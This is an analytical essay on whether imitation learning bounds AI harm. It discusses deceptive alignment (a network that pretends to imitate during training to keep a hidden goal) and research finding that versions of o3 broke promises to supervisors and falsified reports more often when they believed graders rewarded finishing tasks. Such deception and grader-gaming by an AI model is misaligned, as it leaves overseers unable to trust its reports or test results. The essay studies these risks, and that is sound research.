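Cohen and Hutter's answer to the writer Gwern Branwen depends most directly on human limits. In a 2022 story, Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is the superintelligent AI in a tale about a takeover, and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely unless someone prompts the model with such a tale. Even then, they argue, the model would only write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would work. But a learner that combines what thousands of specialists know may be able to write a plan that no single author could. The remaining protection is that someone has to prompt it to do so, and Cohen and Hutter admit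 that people have tried this with a system called ChaosGPT.

### An agent that only pretends to imitate

The most discussed scenario of this kind is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Their examples involve reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitation and then answer it.

Suppose training produces a network that contains an agent with a goal of its own. The agent knows that it is in training and that training will alter it if it predicts badly. So it copies people faithfully to keep its goal intact, then pursues the goal once people start using the system. During training it predicts as well as an honest copy would, so measuring accuracy cannot distinguish the two. If such an agent existed, the teachers' record would put no limit on the harm, because the likelihood ratio could be 1 throughout training and infinite afterwards.

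Cohen and Hutter doubt that the agent would have the necessary beliefs. It would have to think of itself as a program on a computer on Earth, whose outputs affect its own future weights and later the outside world. An agent that cares only about the computation in front of it would help the network predict just as well, and it would be simpler.

They also argue that the agent would do no useful work during training. Another part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and the agent only approves the answer, which takes no skill. Training should therefore gradually repurpose the agent's weights, regardless of the agent's goals. Cohen and Hutter don't regard this as conclusive, because the agent might share its weights with the part that does the useful work. Even so, they expect an ability that training no longer uses to fade. For example, a network that learned to identify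 artists from audio recordings and then trained only on images would gradually lose the first skill.

The argument from idleness mostly still holds when the learner is better than people, because it doesn't depend on the learner's ability, and sampling at a low temperature doesn't change any weights. Even if a planner makes predictions more accurate, its secret goal remains idle. The argument fails if developers go on to use reinforcement learning, because training then rewards the pursuit of results. Many of today's strongest models have had such training, so the argument covers only part of how they were trained.

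The argument about beliefs seems more doubtful for language models. Their training data includes many descriptions of how companies train and release language models, so they already have the information the belief requires. Cohen and Hutter accept that a predictor must understand the outside world, but they doubt that anything would lead any part of it to connect that understanding with its own outputs. Whether training produces this connection is better settled by examining networks than by arguing about which idea is simpler.

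### Can imitation capture open-ended learning?

Byrnes is more pessimistic than Cohen and Hutter about AI as a whole, but less worried about imitation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) argues that an AI can do impressive things in only two practical ways. It can copy people who can do them, or it can search for actions that achieve its objective, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Byrnes expects an AI that searches to be ruthless by default, because it uses any means the objective doesn't rule out, but doesn't expect this of an AI that imitates, because the people it copies mostly aren't ruthless.

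Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that this limits them. People invented writing, science and industry without anyone to copy, and with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors. An AI that could do the same would be worth an enormous amount of money, so developers will keep trying to build one. Either a different kind of AI will overtake language models, or developers will modify language models until they too search for results. Both outcomes would lose the safety of imitation. Language models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so Byrnes may have put the limit too low, unless that ability came from training on results.

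In March 2026 Byrnes argued that imitation can't capture this kind of learning. Suppose a transformer is trained to imitate another network while that network learns the video game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer can learn to play as well as the original did at the end. But the original would keep improving over the next ten million steps by changing its weights. The transformer's weights are frozen, so to keep up it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary activity. Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, and that real transformers may manage the equivalent of a few changes.

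Several commenters replied that a language model can write notes to itself. Its fixed number of layers limits how many steps of thought can build on each other in one pass, but it can write down an intermediate step and continue from there, as with two-hop questions.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on data with everything connected to linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject to read as it works. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, which take time to get used to. The model's weights don't change as it reads, and any notes it writes only add to the text it has to read. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the subject, whereas a person could after some weeks, because a person's brain changes while reading. Nobody has run this experiment. One commenter thought that a model could learn to write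 explanations suited to itself, and that AI research may not require whole new fields.

Notes carry less information than weights do. If a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so writing out a network with 30 million weights, at 16 bits each, would take about 29 million tokens. A learner could instead keep a far shorter record of what it tried and what happened, and work out the lessons again when it needs them. This would require a lot of repeated thinking, and it is unclear how far a real model could take it.

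### Imitating people for longer

Other commenters objected that Byrnes had found a fault in transformers, not in imitation. They argued that people learn, so a system that stops learning is a poor copy of a person. Cole Wyeth, another AI safety researcher, had made the same objection in an earlier debate with Byrnes. Wyeth wants future systems to train only by imitation, with better algorithms that imitate people accurately over much longer periods. Such a system would change its own weights as it worked, using a way of learning it had copied from people.

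Their example was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They considered whether an imitator that had seen AlphaZero's whole history from beginner to grandmaster, a rating of 2500, could continue to 3500 without further training. Both agreed that a frozen transformer could not. Wyeth thought that a future imitator could, if it had a simulated board and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Branwen, who also took part, suggested that a language model could write out possible moves and the resulting positions as text, improve its estimates by looking ahead, and then train on the improved estimates. Byrnes didn't dispute that this might work. But such a system is no longer a pure imitator, because it learns from the outcomes of its own analysis.

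Byrnes also asked what Wyeth's plan would add. He argued that if we had an algorithm that could learn exactly as a trusted person does, we could run a million fast copies of that person and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that it might be hard to imitate someone for a thousand years, since no one has lived that long and it isn't clear what a correct imitation would do.

The same difficulty applies to hidden loss. Suppose drivers at first leave 150 centimetres when they pass a cyclist, then leave two centimetres less each year because nothing bad happens. After a 40-year career they leave 70 centimetres. If injuries are equally rare at every distance down to 70, their record shows no harm from the habit. A perfect copy of how drivers learn would leave ten centimetres after 70 years of experience, which a fast system might collect in a few months. A driver who worked for 70 years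 would do the same, but people retire before the habit matters. The likelihood ratio is 1 wherever we can measure it, but we can't use the record to put a limit on the harm beyond year 40.

Restarting the copy from an early point in the career would restore the limit, but it would also discard everything the copy had learned since then, which was the reason for copying the learning process.

### Choosing which ideas to keep

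In the comments on the February post, Byrnes described a test for any proposal of this kind. In the test, people seal a large number of AI systems in a box with a simulated world, leave them for the equivalent of thousands of years, and then open the box to find that the systems have developed new sciences. Nobody gives the systems any data in the meantime, so they must decide for themselves which of their ideas to learn from. If they keep whatever seems right, Byrnes expects errors to pile up until they fail. To avoid this, they must judge ideas by results. But then, over the centuries, a growing share of what they know comes from ideas selected this way rather than from the human writing they started with.

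In the debate with Wyeth, Byrnes gave the example of a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who are kind to the ghosts. If the player then continues to learn from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind.

How soon a precaution that protects other people becomes rare depends on how much it lowers the chance of success. Suppose 90% of a system's work includes such a precaution. In each round, the system attempts new problems, keeps the work that succeeded, and trains a new system to imitate that work exactly. If work with the precaution is 1% less likely to succeed than work without it, each round multiplies the odds of taking the precaution by 0.99.

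| Rounds | Precaution costs nothing | Success 1% less likely | Success 10% less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 76% |
| 100 | 90% | 77% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 90% | 6% | practically never |

So Byrnes is right about precautions that get in the way of success, even slightly. At one round a day, a precaution that reduces success by 1% would become rare within a year and a half, without anyone deciding to drop it. But the influence of human writing fades unevenly. Habits that don't affect success survive unless inexact copying lets them drift, and precautions that help the work succeed become more common.

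One commenter argued that people, too, judge ideas by results, and that most of them don't become ruthless because their social instincts restrain them. If a system can copy that combination, it might invent new sciences without losing its scruples. Another commenter, who gave this better than even odds, added that people usually choose intermediate goals that fit their values and notice when a success has gone against those values. A system that did the same would test each piece of work against its values as well as for success. In the calculation above, this second test would protect the precaution if the system used it to reject careless work at least 1% more often than careful work.

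Byrnes doubts that the second test would last, because the system also learns and relearns its sense of right and wrong. If the judgement that rejects careless work also makes success a little less likely, selection will weaken it in the same way. The test could last if people kept it outside the learning loop, for instance by having a fixed copy of the original imitator review every round. But that copy would have only the knowledge that people had at the start, so it could recognise carelessness in familiar kinds of work but perhaps not in a science that the system had invented since.

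## How much of language models' superiority comes from imitation

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results on ten more open problems. An unreleased model found the solutions using about $2,000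 worth of computation.

Nobody had solved any of these problems, and hardly anyone alive could have solved even one, but people still contributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one where two ideas could perhaps be combined. Claude supplied a key suggestion towards the end.

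These models first learn mathematics by predicting what mathematicians have written. Developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards results. The argument that a good imitator is as harmless as its teacher covers only the first kind of training, so it doesn't by itself show that the finished model is harmless.

### Two kinds of training in one model

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages of training. Developers first pre-train a base model to predict a huge amount of web text. Next they train it on better text and on worked examples of reasoning, which is still imitation. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Developers now use about a million task environments for this stage, and it usually takes more computation than the first. The developers of a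 model called Beam used 6,144 chips for less than four weeks of pre-training, then 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks of reinforcement learning, which is at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

Computation is a poor measure of what each stage contributes, though, because much of the computation in the last stage goes into producing attempts. Beam made over 100 million attempts, and if a grader marks each one only as a pass or a fail, the marks contain at most 12.5 megabytes of information. The web text contains vastly more. So most of what a model knows probably comes from imitation, even if reinforcement learning greatly affects how the model uses it.

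The stages also overlap. Some developers train several specialist models by reinforcement learning and then train one final model to imitate them all, much as the robotics method RLDG does. Lambert thinks it is unclear whether anyone still has a "true base model" that can hardly reason in writing. Researchers who compare a model before and after reinforcement learning may therefore attribute skills to imitation of people when those skills came from earlier models.

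### Letting the base model try again

If reinforcement learning only makes a model choose good solutions more often, the base model should find the same solutions when it gets more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on several families of models with problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of a model's attempts was right. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model got one attempt, but the base models solved more when each got many. The base models could also produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used, so Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve.

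In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same pattern. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with four billion parameters. The original and the trained copy then answered each of 120 problems from the AIME competition 512 times.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
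|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 100% but lowers the second to zero. The average rises from 6% to 50%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both at least once, while the trained model will solve only the first.

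The comparison may overstate the base model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the researchers marked only the final answer. With 256 independent random guesses, the chance of getting the right answer at least once is 23%. Some of the correct answers that the base model reached only after many attempts may therefore have been lucky guesses.

### Sharpening whole answers

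Another way to separate the stages is to change how the base model's answers are drawn, without any further training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability p(y) of each complete answer y to a power α and rescale:

π(y) = p(y)^α / Σ_z p(z)^α

Sharpening complete answers resembles sampling at a low temperature, but temperature works on one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that sharpening complete answers favours first steps that lead to a few very likely continuations.

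In the earlier chess example, a model that wrote one character at a time opened with Nf3 at temperature zero, although e4 was the most common move. Sharpening the distribution over whole moves, rather than over single characters, would favour e4.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program writes a draft, repeatedly rewrites it from a randomly chosen point, and tends to keep the more probable version. With one final answer per question, this did about as well as a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes better, without using rewards.

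Later work reduced the computation the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that is 7 to 40 times as fast and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that sharpening matters mainly at a few points where the model's prediction is uncertain, so their sampler concentrates its rewriting there.

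But when Zhang and colleagues ran the original sampler with its published settings, it didn't match reinforcement learning. MATH-500, in the first two rows, is an easier test than AIME.

| Test and model | Ordinary sampling | Always the likeliest token | Sharpened answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 4 billion parameters | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, 8 billion | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
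| AIME 2024, 4 billion | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, 8 billion | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, 4 billion | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, 8 billion | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Sharpening achieved about a fifth of reinforcement learning's gain on MATH-500 and no consistent gain on AIME. The sampler may partly explain this shortfall. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text tends to be very probable, so a method that favors probable text can get stuck in it. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning is only sharpening.

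### Changing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where the gain arises. They built a hybrid that ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same text. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the hybrid recovered 90% of the improvement.

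| Version | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with every answer starting "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using the base model's own likeliest token where the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright" and often writes "Wait" before checking its work. Inserting "Wait" by rule did harm, though, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. In a sample of successful answers to problems that the base model had failed, three-quarters of the replacements looked like ordinary changes of wording.

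With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61% for either model alone. The trained model's choices were therefore useful even where its own attempts were no longer varied enough to take advantage of them. This suggests that imitation had supplied most of the skill needed to carry out a solution, and that the base model often went wrong because it lacked a few good decisions. Zhang and colleagues say the result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning.

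### Moves that were almost never played

Other researchers think reinforcement learning can build new skills out of old ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for evidence in chess, where researchers can estimate how likely a model is to play each legal move before and after training. They trained models with between 5 million and a billion parameters to predict human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of possible play, and finally used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move was right.

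If this last stage of training only sharpened the model's move probabilities, each new probability would be the old one raised to a fixed power and rescaled. That formula fitted only moderately well, and the best power varied a lot between positions. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three. But it also more often reinforced a wrong move the model already favoured, which may explain why the larger models gained little when allowed 16 attempts.

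A model that plays a move with a probability just under 5% can already make that move, though it rarely does. If the probability is 4%, the model has a 98% chance of finding the move at least once in 100 tries. But if a puzzle needs four such moves in a row, the model would solve it about once in 390,000 attempts before training, and could solve it every time afterwards. Whether we call that a new ability or a better selection of old ones is mostly a choice of words.

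The experiment also shows that final performance depends heavily on the imitation stage. Among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, those that had predicted human games better almost always ended up better at puzzles, with a rank correlation as high as 0.99. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematics.

### What reselection would guarantee

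If reinforcement learning mostly reselects from what the base model could already write, hidden loss is at most the base model's loss multiplied by the largest likelihood ratio. That ratio is always finite, because a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, but it can be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

Even the hybrid, which seemed to show how little reinforcement learning changes, differs greatly from the base model. Its answers averaged 6,217 tokens, of which about 249 came from the trained model. The base model ranked each of those tokens second or lower, so it gave each a probability of at most 50%. Each replacement therefore at least doubles the ratio of the answer's probability under the hybrid to its probability under the base model. An answer with 249 replacements is at least 2²⁴⁹, or about 10⁷⁵, times as likely under the hybrid.

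The ratio for a whole class of answers can be much smaller. Correct answers became only 1.8 times as common under the hybrid, because many different texts lead to the right number. A particular kind of harm may likewise become only slightly more common, or rarer. But to measure that ratio, someone has to name the harm and count how often it occurs, and nobody has done that for hidden loss.

The base model also only approximates the people who wrote its training text, so a finite ratio to the base model doesn't imply a finite ratio to those people. Penalties for departing from an imitator have the same limitation.

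If reinforcement learning adds something new, the teachers' record sets no limit, but experiments that count attempts can hardly detect this. Suppose a proof requires 100 ideas and the base model has a 1% chance of producing each one when it is needed. The base model would then find the proof once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts. The proof is technically within the base model's support, but a test with 256 attempts couldn't distinguish it from a proof that the base model could never write. The experiments above also used small models with far less reinforcement learning than the models that solve famous problems, so reinforcement learning may contribute much more in those.

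This is less worrying than it sounds for mathematics, because a proof checker examines every step, so a model can't earn a good score by hiding a flaw in its proof. But a verified proof can still be hard to learn from. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a conventional paper in English, and its 17 million lines of verified code don't explain to mathematicians why the result is true. Most other work has no checker of this quality, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing what people wanted.

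### Models that follow the grader

Such a model is hard to recognise, because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change that belief, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader.

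The researchers first tried this method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right one, but it worked less well for the model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the preference for the grader grew as training went on, while preferences between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two.

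Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. One set of documents said that graders reward finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set said the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Graders reward finishing the task | Graders reward honesty |
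|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

After learning that graders reward finishing the task, the early version broke its promise 1.7 times as often, and the late version 9.7 times as often. The late version also falsified reports far more often under that belief in a second test. Its honesty therefore depended more on what it believed graders reward. This doesn't mean reinforcement learning made o3 less honest in general. Before seeing any documents, the late version broke its promise about 87% of the time, and the early version's rate was well above 40%.

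This makes good test results less reassuring. A late version that believes its honesty is being graded would look better than the early one, with 9% broken promises instead of 24%. If people then used it where it expected a different grader, or none, the test result would be a poor guide to its honesty there.

Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, for example that later versions remember the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. With that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in another, Kimi K2.5.

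The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the forum author vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The increase did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the method may work less well on that model.

### Why following the grader could spread

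Whether a habit spreads during reinforcement learning depends partly on how many kinds of task reward it. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either by a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader wants, which works everywhere. At first, each trick is 100 times as common as the general strategy. Each round of training uses one kind of task and doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds in it. After ten rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task, the weights compare as follows:

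| Kinds of task | Doublings for each trick | Doublings for the general strategy | Weight of the general strategy relative to a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.1 |

Every row has the same amount of training, but the general strategy wins only when the tasks are varied. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. Reward-seeking comes to dominate in that model if the tasks are varied enough, though it needs more variety when it starts out rarer.

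Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers checked it against real training runs. It too predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The largest training runs have about a million environments, which is plenty of variety.

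The same arithmetic applies to good habits. Checking one's work also earns reward in many kinds of task, so it should spread too. Honesty will spread if graders can recognise it and reward it. But a model that is honest only when a grader could tell the difference would earn at least as much reward in every environment as one that is always honest.
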